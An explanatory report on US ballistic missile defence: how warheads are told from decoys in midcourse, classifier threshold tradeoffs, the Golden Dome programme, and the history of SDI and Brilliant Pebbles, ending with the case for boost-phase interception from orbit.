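# Space-based missile defence and the use of AI to tell warheads from decoys

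## How a long-range missile flies and why decoys matter in space

Ballistic missile defence is the attempt to destroy a missile, or the warhead it carries, before the warhead reaches its target. The United States has worked on it for more than 65 years, mostly against intercontinental ballistic missiles, which have ranges above 5,500 km. The engines of these missiles burn for only a few minutes. The warhead, a nuclear weapon in a protective re-entry vehicle, then coasts through space among whatever else the missile has released. Finding it there has remained difficult through every change of programme. Some of the other objects may be decoys, meant to be mistaken for the warhead. A defence that cannot tell them apart may hit the wrong object, or fire at so many that it runs out of interceptors.

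People who have studied missile defence fall roughly into three camps. Some want to strike the missile from orbit before it releases any warheads or decoys. Others expect better sensors and software to pick out the warhead, and a third group thinks the attacker will keep the advantage whatever the defender builds. This debate was already under way during the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme President Reagan announced in 1983. Golden Dome, the programme President Trump ordered in January 2025, has revived it. All three positions rest on a few facts about how a missile flies.

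### Forty minutes from launch to impact

A missile fired from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 km. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) puts the flight at about 40 minutes. North Korea has tested missiles that could cover the distance. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 has an estimated maximum range of 13,000 km, and the newer, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 about 15,000 km.

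The boost phase, when the engines are burning, comes first and lasts three to five minutes on most current missiles. The exhaust is bright enough for satellites to detect. The Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, and the Hwasong-18 for only about 170 because solid-fuelled missiles accelerate faster. During this phase the missile is a single large, hot target with the warhead still attached, but no working system could hit it.

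The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The warhead separates from the final stage and coasts along an arc far above the atmosphere. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, by far the longest part of the journey. Midcourse interception is attractive mainly because it leaves time, in principle, for more than one attempt.

The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km, and it is over in less than a minute. (The three durations are round figures for a range of flights, and they do not quite add up to Boston's 40 minutes.)

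### Why light and heavy objects travel together

In space, an object's mass has no effect on its path. Earth pulls harder on a heavy object than on a light one, but the heavy object also needs proportionately more force to change its motion. The force of gravity on an object of mass *m* at distance *r* from Earth's centre is *GMm/r²*, where *M* is the mass of Earth and *G* is a constant. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is *GM/r²* for any object at that distance. The object's path therefore depends only on its position and velocity when it is released. A warhead and a scrap of insulation that leave the missile at the same place and at nearly the same velocity will follow nearly the same arc for half an hour.

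During re-entry, however, the atmosphere separates light decoys from warheads at no cost to the defence and without software. The drag on a falling object depends on its size, shape and speed and on the density of the air, but not on its mass. The same drag slows a light object more than a heavy one, so a light, bulky decoy slows sharply while a dense warhead slows much less.

The American Physical Society estimates that the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the final 10 seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A long-range missile's warhead travels at more than seven kilometres a second in space, so even without slowing down it would cover only about 70 km in that time. An interceptor that waits until the decoys are gone must therefore be extremely fast and based close to the target. Such a battery can protect a city or a command post, but covering a whole country would take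 a great many of them.

Comparisons with Israel's Iron Dome or the US Patriot system can be misleading because those systems intercept shorter-range weapons inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't help the attacker.

### The threat cloud

The warhead and the decoys and debris travelling with it form what specialists call the threat cloud. Discrimination is the task of deciding which objects in the cloud are warheads.

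A defence has to pick out the warhead from other objects even if the attacker has packed no decoys. The missile's spent upper stage drifts along with the warhead, as do the modules that steered and released it, fragments from the separation, pieces of insulation and debris from unburned fuel. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares these objects to a junk pile in its explainer *How It Works*. The warhead is only about a metre long, and to radar and infrared sensors it can look much like some of the discarded hardware. In 2012 the US National Academies reviewed the country's missile defences for Congress and concluded, in a passage that the American Physical Society quotes, that no practical system can avoid having to find the warhead amid the material around it.

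Decoys make the task harder because the attacker intends them to deceive, and the defence is unlikely to know in advance what they look like. They are one kind of countermeasure, which is anything the attacker does to defeat the defence. In June 2024 North Korea announced that it had tested a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy, but South Korean military video indicates that the test probably failed.

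Hitting the right object matters more for present US midcourse defences than for some early designs, which relied on nuclear explosions in space. The present systems use a kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that separates from its booster rocket, steers into the target and destroys it by the force of the collision. A kill vehicle has no explosive charge to make up for a near miss and can destroy only the one object it hits, so if it hits a piece of the missile's booster, the warhead continues towards its target.

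### An engagement, step by step

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system the United States has deployed to defend its mainland against long-range missiles. It has 44 interceptors, with 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*. It has hit its target in a little more than half of its tests. The American Physical Society describes how the system would deal with a North Korean missile.

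Detection takes less than a minute. Satellites register the heat of the engines, and radars near the launch site, including two in Japan, pick up the rising missile.

Large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland track the objects after the engines have burned out. These radars work at relatively low frequencies. They can track where the cloud of objects is going, but CSIS notes that radars of this kind have trouble distinguishing one object from another inside it.

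Control centres then predict where an interceptor could meet the warhead and, before the sorting is complete, fire one or more interceptors towards that point. Each booster reaches about 7.2 km a second and then releases a kill vehicle 1.4 metres long. After that, the kill vehicle can make only modest corrections with its small thrusters.

Radars keep sorting warheads from decoys while the interceptor is in flight, and two radars specialize in this. The Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Clear, Alaska, can watch several missiles over long stretches of their flight, though with limited sharpness. The Sea-Based X-band Radar, on a floating platform whose home port is in Hawaii, produces a sharper image, but its field of view is very narrow and it helps only if the Navy has already moved it to the right place. The ground can send the kill vehicle only a limited amount of information from these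 radars.

The kill vehicle then tries to identify the warhead on its own. Its infrared sensor measures the heat that each object gives off, and its onboard computer compares the measurements with stored information on how a warhead should look and any data received from the ground. The objects come into view only about one minute before the expected collision. They appear as points of light until the last few seconds, when they are some tens of kilometres away and start to show a visible size. For most of that minute, the computer must therefore choose its target by how the points change in brightness and position.

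If the choice is right and the steering works, the collision destroys the warhead. The defence then checks whether this happened, using the Alaskan radar to observe the debris and 22 infrared sensors aboard commercial satellites to record the flash of the impact. The flash may be enough to tell a heavy warhead from a light decoy, but the American Physical Society is less sure that it could tell a warhead from a piece of the booster. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that missile defence commanders did not regard the satellite system as proven.

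This last step matters because a reliable check would let the defence use fewer interceptors. It could fire, look at the result, and fire again only if the warhead had survived, a tactic known as shoot-look-shoot. No test of Ground-based Midcourse Defense has used it. The alternative is to send four or five interceptors at every object that could be the warhead. At that rate, 44 interceptors cover eight to eleven objects, whether those objects arrive on one missile or ten.

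The Next Generation Interceptor, which Lockheed Martin is developing, should ease the shortage somewhat by carrying several kill vehicles on each booster. The Pentagon expected to field the first ones in 2028, but problems with a motor have since delayed the programme by 18 months, as Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. The extra kill vehicles will let the defence hit more objects but won't help it tell warheads from decoys.

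### Two kinds of error

The computer on the kill vehicle runs a classifier, which is software that uses radar and infrared data to label each object "warhead" or "not warhead". A typical classifier turns the measurements into a score for how closely the object resembles a warhead, then labels the object a warhead if the score is above a threshold. Engineers may write the scoring rule by hand, or a machine-learning program may derive it from examples. Either way, the classifier can miss a warhead by labelling it harmless, or create a false target by labelling a decoy or a piece of debris a warhead.

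Reducing the risk of missing a warhead can mean shooting at more harmless objects, as an invented example shows. A cloud contains one warhead and 30 other objects, and the defence scores each from 0 to 1 and shoots at those above a threshold. The radar has had a poor view of the warhead, which scores only 0.6. If the threshold is 0.8, two pieces of debris pass and the warhead does not, so the defence shoots at the debris and the warhead hits a city. If the operators lower the threshold to 0.5, the warhead passes, but so do nine other objects. Firing four interceptors at each of the ten would use 40 of the defence's 44 interceptors on one missile.

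Missing a warhead is far worse than firing at a decoy. A ground-based interceptor costs about 70 million dollars, while the American Physical Society estimates that a single nuclear explosion over a major US city could kill a million people. Any commander would therefore set a low threshold for treating an object as a warhead and accept many false targets. CSIS notes that a defence whose sensors identify objects poorly has to engage more of them to avoid missing the warhead. But a low threshold is safe only while interceptors last, because once they are gone, every further warhead gets through, however well the software has labelled it.

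Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the defence needs a wider gap between the scores of warheads and those of everything else, which requires better measurements or a better way of using them. An attacker who knows this will try to narrow the gap. Much of the disagreement over missile defence is about whether it is cheaper to widen the gap or to narrow it.

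### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14186, *The Iron Dome for America*, which gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to submit a plan for defending the country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from major powers and smaller states. The programme is now known as Golden Dome. The plan was to include satellites that track missiles in flight, large numbers of interceptors in orbit that can strike missiles during the boost phase, and interceptors nearer the ground for warheads that get past the upper layers. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025), also lists means of defeating missiles before launch. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more satellites for the tracking layer, according to the U.S. Space Force's *golden dome for america* news page.

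Space-based interceptors are the newest and most disputed layer. In the ideal case, according to Scoles's *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (2026), satellites detect a launch and pass the missile's path to an interceptor in orbit, which strikes before the missile has released a warhead or decoys. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Space Force signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to 3.2 billion dollars, for interceptor prototypes. Via Satellite's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion to 12 Companies for Space-Based Interceptor Work* (2026) lists large contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman alongside newer firms such as SpaceX and Anduril. The goal is to demonstrate a working capability by 2028. According to the Space Force's announcement, *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, the interceptors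 are to work in midcourse as well as in boost. Those that engage in midcourse will face the same threat cloud as the interceptors in Alaska.

The agreements set up a contest with four milestones and a prize at each. General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, announced in August 2026 that the 12 contractors had passed the ground tests at the first milestone. On 30 November Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the group writing the control software for the armed satellites, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group developing interceptor technology. *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (trend.at, 2026) gives the reason as weak performance at that same milestone. SpaceX remains in the hardware contest, according to *马斯克没能全部拿下“金穹”，SpaceX软件方案出局* (2026) on the Chinese news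 site 凤凰网. Flight tests should begin in 2027, and each team that passes the second milestone will receive 126 million dollars.

The programme's declared first aims are much narrower than the order. On 17 September 2026 Guetlein said that it was giving priority to defence against a surprise strike on the country's leaders and against an attack by a "rogue nation", meaning a smaller missile state such as North Korea. The Arms Control Association, in *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), calls this the first public detail from a Pentagon official on how the department would realistically carry out the order. The first stage of his plan, to be completed by 2028, connects mostly existing systems, and the second, to be completed by 2035, adds newer technologies. On 19 November a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop, for *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director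 argues* (2026), that the first operational capability was still due by the summer of 2028. Guetlein puts the cost at 185 billion dollars over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates 1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that would meet all the order's requirements. Congress has not yet agreed on funding for 2027.

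## What the Strategic Defense Initiative tried and learned

Proposals to shoot down missiles from orbit are older than SDI. Baucom (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, finds most of the reasoning in a Pentagon paper of July 1960. According to that paper, a missile is easiest to destroy while its engines burn, and an attacker can hardly disguise it then. Only a satellite seemed likely to reach it in time. The defence would need many thousands of interceptors, of which only a small fraction would be in position at any moment. Whether the country could afford them would depend on their reliability and the enemy's response. Baucom was the official historian of the SDI organization and its successor agency, and he draws on internal papers and interviews with the people who ran the programme.

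### Why the defence had to start early

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan told a television audience that he was starting a research programme to find out whether defences could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged him a month earlier to put more weight on missile defence. Some analysts feared a Soviet first strike that would cripple American nuclear forces and still leave Moscow enough weapons to destroy American cities. Reagan did not say how the defence would work. Over the following months a panel led by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied that question and recommended a layered defence, with separate weapons for each phase of a missile's flight.

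A layered defence can do well even if each of its weapons is mediocre. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 missiles each carry ten warheads and 50 decoys, and that each layer stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. With only a midcourse and a terminal layer, 2,000 of the 10,000 warheads survive midcourse and 400 land. Adding a boost-phase layer cuts the number that land to 80. It also cuts the number of objects in midcourse from 60,000 to 12,000, because a missile destroyed early takes its decoys with it. A midcourse layer that had to examine all 60,000 in half an hour would probably stop fewer than 80% of the warheads. The boost-phase layer doesn't make each object easier to identify, though, because one in six is still a warhead.

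Soviet missiles with several warheads gave the defence a little extra time, because after the main engines stopped, a small manoeuvring stage called the bus released the warheads and decoys in sequence. *Strategic Defense*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, describes the bus as a valuable target that becomes less so with each warhead it releases.

### Weighing objects with a beam

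Much of the early enthusiasm was for beam weapons, which cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, surveyed the candidates for a defence in orbit, including particle beams, microwaves and several kinds of laser, one of them powered by a nuclear explosion. By then it was becoming clear that none of these would be ready soon or affordable. The American Physical Society confirmed this in its 1987 study of directed-energy weapons, which concluded that the candidates needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Even in the best case, it found, an informed decision about them would require a decade or more of intensive research.

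Another possible use of beams, which needed less power, was to help tell warheads from decoys. The methods SDI researchers explored for this differed in how much the defence did to the object. Passive sensing means observing the object with infrared sensors on satellites or rockets. Active sensing means illuminating it with a radar or laser and studying the reflection. An attacker has some control over how an object looks to either kind of sensor. In interactive discrimination, the most ambitious idea, the defence would disturb each object and watch how it responded.

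Mass was the property worth measuring, but a sensor cannot work it out from an object's path through space. A particle beam would have measured it instead. An accelerator in orbit would fire neutral hydrogen atoms at each object in turn, because Earth's magnetic field bends the path of charged particles. The atoms would make the object give off neutrons and gamma rays, and a heavy object would produce enough for a detector on another satellite to measure. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) envisages tens to hundreds of accelerators in orbit and hundreds of detector satellites, with deployment between 2000 and 2010 on very optimistic assumptions.

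SDI tested pieces of this in space. In February 1988 its Delta 181 mission released test objects in orbit and observed them with several kinds of sensor, which gave designers measurements to compare with their predictions. In 1989 the Beam Experiment Aboard a Rocket carried a small accelerator above the atmosphere and showed that a particle beam would travel through space. That was a necessary step, but far short of aiming a beam at thousands of fast-moving objects and measuring the faint signal from each.

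In February 1989, a panel of the Army Science Board reported that midcourse discrimination was the "dominant concern" at that stage of the programme. It expected that passive and active sensors would need reinforcement as the threat grew more sophisticated. The United States never built the orbiting accelerators.

### A real collision and a false claim

As beam weapons fell out of favour, SDI turned to destroying targets by collision. The Army had shown in June 1984 that this was possible. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007), written by the historical office of the Army's missile defence command, describes the test. A missile carrying a mock warhead took off from California. About 20 minutes later, an interceptor launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and released a kill vehicle weighing nearly 1,200 kg. The vehicle found the mock warhead with an infrared sensor and unfurled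 a net of metal spokes four metres across. They collided more than 185 km up, at a combined speed of over six kilometres a second.

The engineers had listed discrimination among the problems the experiment should resolve, and the kill vehicle's computer assessed every object in view to decide which was the target. *Success in U.S. missile tests*, a newspaper report from June 1984, states that the sensor could detect a source no warmer than a human body from more than 1,600 km away against the cold of space. The Army's chief of information said that the three earlier attempts had failed, but the Eagle described them as "not completely successful" and reported that they supplied 90% of the data required.

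In August 1993 the New York Times, quoting four former Reagan administration officials, reported that the Pentagon had rigged the 1984 test to deceive the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. The Los Angeles Times relayed the story the same day in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. The central allegation was that a beacon on the target had guided the interceptor to it. William Inglis, the test director, told Time that the beacon existed but served only for range safety.

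The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), Congress's auditor, investigated. Its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) cleared the fourth test of the main charge, finding that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor and destroyed the target by colliding with it. For the first two flights, however, the Army had prepared to make a near miss look like a hit in order to influence Soviet perceptions. The Pentagon dropped this deception plan before the third flight. Some of the hardware stayed aboard the target but did not affect the interceptor. The auditors also found that the Pentagon had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see, which they considered reasonable given the doubts about the sensor's performance. Congress heard about neither the plan nor the change to the target.

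The Eagle's account says the test was not rigged but mentions neither of those findings, which matter for telling warheads from decoys. The 1984 flight is good evidence that one object can hit another at these speeds, but much weaker evidence that a sensor can find a warhead its owner wants to hide.

SDI's next collision avoided that difficulty by using a target with its engine firing. Coughlin (1992), writing in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that worked on the Delta 180 mission, recalls that the team had one year and used conventional radar. The team expected its guidance to bring the interceptor within about 30 metres of the target and knew that a hit was not especially likely, but the two spacecraft collided in September 1986.

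### The verdict of 1988

By then SDI's managers planned to deploy a defence in three phases. The first, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought could arrive between 1995 and 2000 if everything went well, would fire rockets from satellites at missiles and their buses, and rockets from the ground at warheads in space. It generally would not attack warheads in midcourse from orbit, which made sorting objects easier. The office estimated that such a system would stop between a few and a modest fraction of Soviet warheads in a full-scale attack.

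SDI officials replied that a defence could still be useful if it chose which targets to protect, a tactic they called adaptive preferential defence. The agency illustrated it with 2,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets, one at each of 500 and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it intercepts warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects the targets that face a single warhead, it saves all 500 and has enough interceptors left to save another 166.

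The gain depends on an accurate count of the warheads heading for each target. Suppose nine decoys accompany each warhead and the sensors can't tell them apart. A target under attack by one warhead then needs ten interceptors, and the same 1,000 interceptors save 100 targets instead of 666. The Office of Technology Assessment also objected that the tactic required the first-phase sensors to separate warheads from decoys, which no one had yet proved they could do.

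The agency therefore considered discrimination key to everything after the first phase. As the Soviet threat grew, the defence would soon need it just to maintain its performance. With more money than Congress had so far provided, research might establish by the mid-to-late 1990s whether the necessary components were feasible. Deploying the first phase before then would mean betting that they were, accepting a defence that would become less effective as Soviet missiles improved, or hoping to persuade Moscow to disarm. The agency also doubted that anyone could trust such complex software without realistic tests, a separate dispute that continued after the programme ended.

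SDI officials believed that enough time and money would resolve the open questions. Readers could hardly judge this for themselves, because the Defense Department would not clear for publication the three chapters on countermeasures and on attacks against the defence itself. The agency published the chapters' tables of contents and a summary of their conclusions, and complained that the secrecy stifled debate at home without hiding anything from adversaries.

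### Nitze's tests

Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, set the standard by which both sides judged these plans. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, he said the United States should deploy a defence only if it worked, could survive an attack on itself, and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence would cost the defender less than overcoming the addition would cost the attacker.

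The last condition compares two costs. Let *A* be what the attacker pays to add one more object that the defence feels obliged to shoot at, and *D* what the defence pays to shoot at it. The defence meets the condition if *D* is smaller than *A*. When the object is a warhead on a new missile, *A* is large and the defence may meet it. When the object is a decoy that the sensors can't rule out, *A* may be very small while *D* stays the same. At today's price of about 70 million dollars for a ground-based interceptor, a defence that fires four at each suspicious object spends 280 million dollars on every decoy it fails to recognize. Better sorting helps because the defence doesn't fire at the decoys it recognizes, which brings *D* close to zero for them.

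It was no easier to show that the system could survive an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that by the mid-1990s the Soviet Union could have large numbers of nuclear-armed weapons that could climb directly to a satellite's orbit, and that these would especially threaten the first two phases. Early estimates of the cost race with the Soviet Union were also discouraging. Christopher Cunningham, who led a strategic defence group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that stopping the Soviet missiles of the 1990s would take 30,000 to 40,000 kill vehicles in orbit. Many of the missiles would still get through if the Soviets used decoys and other countermeasures.

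### From garages to pebbles

The 1987 first-phase design would have put about ten interceptors in each of several hundred large satellites, which the designers called garages. One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and everything in it. By April 1988 the estimated cost of the first phase had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion.

Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, proposed replacing the garages with thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately. Each would have its own sensors and computer and be made largely from parts like those in video cameras and scientific workstations. He called them Brilliant Pebbles, to distinguish them from the earlier "smart rocks". An enemy would have to attack them one by one. Once a human commander had authorized them to fire, they would select and pursue their own targets and signal to one another which missile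 each had taken.

Wood wanted the interceptors to strike before the missiles released anything, so that one interceptor could destroy as many as ten warheads. Charles Infosino, who led the first systematic review of the concept, told Baucom that Wood had confined the interceptors to the early part of the flight to avoid having to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse.

The price attracted as much attention as the design. Wood thought that about 7,000 interceptors would be enough and that the worst imaginable attack might require 100,000. He expected mass production to cut the cost of each to 100,000 dollars, so even the larger number would cost 10 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles*, from about 1989, gives several hundred thousand dollars apiece, compared with nine million for an interceptor in a garage. Henry Cooper, who ran SDI from 1990, put the cost of 1,000 interceptors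 at 11 billion dollars in 1991 prices, including launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement for each. That is 11 million per interceptor in orbit, more than a hundred times Wood's target for the hardware alone.

The design also got heavier. In 1988 Wood thought an effective interceptor could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kg. The later Livermore design weighed about 50 kg with its protective shell and booster stage, and the kill vehicle alone weighed 8.5 kg. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reported in April 1989 that early propulsion tests had gone well but that the sensors and computer were still being designed.

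General George Monahan, who took over SDI early in 1989, commissioned several reviews. A study by JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the government, found no obvious "show-stopper". The group liked the idea of interceptors choosing their own targets. Such interceptors would waste some shots, but the extra ones needed would probably cost less than a central control system, which would also be hard to defend. The report also listed unsolved problems, including "serious countermeasures threats" and the weakness of commercial electronics in a nuclear environment. SDI's chief scientist later told Baucom that the "show-stopper" phrase was meant as an endorsement that the press could not twist.

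The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found no fundamental flaw in Brilliant Pebbles. In an exercise, a team playing the attackers found that the design faced only the countermeasures that any weapon in orbit would face. A cost review put the whole first phase at 55 billion dollars with Brilliant Pebbles and 69 billion with the older interceptors. In 1990 SDI chose Brilliant Pebbles as its weapon for orbit.

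### Back to the decoys

Meanwhile, the enemy Wood had designed them for was disappearing. In March 1990 Cooper, who was not yet SDI's director, wrote an independent review that recommended refocusing the programme on defence against limited attacks, either an accidental launch or a few missiles from a smaller state. President Bush adopted the plan in January 1991, during the Gulf War, when television viewers were watching Iraqi missiles fall on Israel and Saudi Arabia.

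Cooper also wanted Brilliant Pebbles to attack warheads in midcourse. This would give the defence more chances to intercept, but it brought back the problem Wood had tried to avoid. The interceptors were not built to find cool objects in dark space, and Cooper acknowledged that any midcourse system would have to solve discrimination, which he called very difficult. He suggested this might take several hundred more satellites with better infrared sensors.

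Livermore proposed that each Brilliant Pebble carry about a dozen miniature interceptors, each weighing less than a kilogram, to use against warheads and countermeasures. Like the extra kill vehicles on today's Next Generation Interceptor, they would have given the defence more shots without helping it tell warheads from decoys.

### Three flights and a stop-work order

Brilliant Pebbles flew three times and never attempted an interception. On 25 August 1990 a rocket carried its sensors to an altitude of about 200 km to watch the rocket's own burning upper stage. A bolt on the protective cover fired too early, and the test lost its data link 81 seconds after launch. A second flight had similar aims. In the third, on 22 October 1992, a kill vehicle was supposed to approach within ten metres of a small target with its engine running. Pieces began to fall off the booster 17 seconds after launch,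 and safety officers destroyed it at 55 seconds. The interceptor's design caused neither failure, so engineers learned nothing about the design from them.

The main objection in Congress was legal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned missile defences in space and by then allowed each side a single ground site with 100 interceptors. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 called for generous research funds for Brilliant Pebbles but kept them out of the first system to be deployed. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked GAO to examine the claims about Brilliant Pebbles. Its auditors reported in March 1992 that the estimates of effectiveness came from computer simulations of 40 attacks and rested on many unproven assumptions, including some about how quickly the interceptors would receive permission to fire. Cooper replied that simulation was normal engineering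 practice at that stage.

At a hearing that April, Nunn accused Cooper of planning to spend 2.6 billion dollars on a weapon that Congress had excluded, at the expense of the ground site it had asked for. Congress then cut the budget for interceptors in orbit from 465 million dollars to 300 million. The Clinton administration cut the budget further and renamed the project. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the "end of the Star Wars era". SDI had by then cost more than 30 billion dollars, according to GAO. On 1 December a stop-work order written by James Carlson ended what was left of Brilliant Pebbles. Carlson cited reduced funding and a decision to support only one kill vehicle programme, and called the termination regrettable.

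### Politics or physics

The programme's defenders hold that it ended for political reasons, not because of physics. Arno Ledebuhr, who led the interceptor's sensor work at Livermore, argues this in an essay in the *Defense Dossier* collection by Schneider, Ziarnick and colleagues (2025). He points to the favourable reviews and to Clementine, a probe that the Pentagon and NASA launched in 1994 with sensors adapted from Brilliant Pebbles. Clementine sent back about 1.8 million images of the Moon and operated for a complete orbit without help from the ground. Ledebuhr thinks a modern version could put 20,000 interceptors in orbit for less than 20 billion dollars, because satellites and launches have become so much cheaper.

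Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, accept the point about launch costs but reject the conclusion. They re-examine a 1990 paper by Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two physicists who championed the idea, which argued that Brilliant Pebbles would pass Nitze's cost test. The paper assumed the defence would have about 600 seconds to catch the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, before it finished releasing warheads. Using data on a space rocket built from the same stages, Lair and colleagues calculate that the engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds. Even with another 100 seconds for the bus to release the warheads, the total is below 370. A shorter window requires more interceptors in orbit for every missile, which shifts the cost comparison towards the attacker. Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, had objected in 1990 that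 the Soviets could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds.

Both sides consider a missile easier to hit while it is under power and expect defence to become much harder once it has released its decoys. Neither argues for a return to garage satellites. They disagree about how much time an attacker would leave the defence to respond and how much it would cost to be ready in that time. The 1989 reviews are a poor guide to these questions because, although the reviewers looked for a fundamental flaw in the concept and found none, they had no flight data on an interceptor chasing a missile.

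Ledebuhr is right about why the programme ended. Congress and two administrations withdrew the money because of the treaty, the fading Soviet threat and competing priorities. No test had shown whether the design could work. Clementine proved that the cameras and much of the electronics worked in space, but photographing the Moon is much easier than hitting an accelerating rocket. The contractors had scheduled further flight tests for 1994 and 1995, but the Department of Defense inspector general recorded in April 1994 that they would not take place.

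## The case for striking before the decoys are released

Brilliant Pebbles ended before anyone had tested its central idea, but the idea still has supporters. They argue that a defence that can't reliably tell warheads from decoys should attack missiles before the decoys are released. During the boost phase, before its engines burn out, a missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, and one collision can keep all of them from reaching the target. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos laboratory made this argument in *SDI: Is Its Future Past?* (1990). He judged the race between decoys and passive sensors to be roughly even at the time, but he doubted that the sensors could keep up. A boost-phase layer would let the defence avoid that race.

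### One bright target

Arno Ledebuhr, a former Brilliant Pebbles engineer, describes a missile under power as "slow, bright, and free of decoys" in his essay for Schneider and colleagues. Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, put the temperature of a booster in powered flight at about 3,000 kelvin during the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's online event *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* in August 2025. An object coasting through space is near room temperature, about 300 kelvin. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a surface ten times as hot gives off about 10,000 times as much.

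Griffin said a booster is so hot that a sensor looking for it can hardly miss it, and that a booster that happens to be within an interceptor's range is "a pretty easy kill". This concession carries more weight because he thinks boost-phase interception is a bad idea for other reasons.

Canavan added that the flame is hard to hide or imitate. After the main engines stop, the bus that releases the warheads is much dimmer, but he thought the defence could still find it with modest use of radar or lasers.

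The same logic applies to other payloads that are harder to stop once they separate. In 1999 Canavan applied it to shorter-range missiles that scatter many small bomblets early in flight. He wrote that the general solution was to attack these missiles during the boost phase or before launch, though attempts to find them on the ground had not gone well. An article from the US Air Force's Air University extends the argument to hypersonic glide vehicles, which ride a rocket to high speed and then manoeuvre towards the target. According to the article, attacking them from orbit during boost is far more cost-effective than defending from the ground.

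### Why from orbit

An interceptor has to be close to a missile to catch it in boost. Lair and colleagues, who oppose the idea, estimate that the missiles in China's new northern silos burn for about 190 seconds. If the defence fires after 30 seconds, an interceptor travelling at six kilometres a second, the speed most of the original proposals assumed, could cover at most 960 km in the remaining 160. The silos near Hami are roughly 2,000 km from the nearest coast, so an interceptor fired from a ship could not reach their missiles in time, and the only closer land belongs to China and its neighbours. The Russian silos at Uzhur, in Siberia, are also too far from the sea.

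A satellite can pass over any of these places. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation describes an "overlayer" of small satellites that could engage a missile whatever its launch point or destination. The interceptors in Alaska, by contrast, are thousands of kilometres away and cannot engage the missile until it approaches. Gopalaswamy and Dant go further in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), arguing that only a defence with its sensors and first layer of interceptors in orbit can engage early enough to matter.

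Attacking during the boost phase also makes the missile's route irrelevant. President Putin has suggested that Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, could reach the United States over the South Pole and so avoid most American radars, which face north. Lair and colleagues accept that a boost-phase defence would close off this option, because it would strike before the missile had turned north or south.

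### The cost argument of Canavan and Teller

Because satellites keep moving, most of them are over an ocean or the wrong continent at any moment, but all of them add to the cost of the defence. The absentee ratio is the number of satellites that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given launch. Any claim that the defence would be cheaper than the missiles must account for this ratio.

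Boost-phase defence does better on Nitze's test because the attacker has to add a whole missile, not just a decoy, to create one more target. The defence's cost of stopping that missile is the price of one interceptor multiplied by the absentee ratio. Canavan estimated that if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles at once, about 20% of the interceptors would be within range, which gives a ratio of five. At a hypothetical two million dollars per interceptor, stopping one missile would cost ten million. He regarded a simultaneous launch as the worst case, since in a drawn-out attack every interceptor would pass over the launch area within a few hours.

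Canavan expected the Soviets to respond by replacing old missiles with faster ones in more compact fields, which might cut the share of interceptors within range tenfold. In the invented example, the ratio would rise to 50 and the cost of stopping a missile to 100 million dollars. The defence could restore the balance by making its interceptors ten times cheaper, which Canavan saw as the purpose of the Brilliant Pebbles research. He thought the competition could be close and called its outcome unknown. He also objected that critics commonly compared the interceptors of the day with future missiles.

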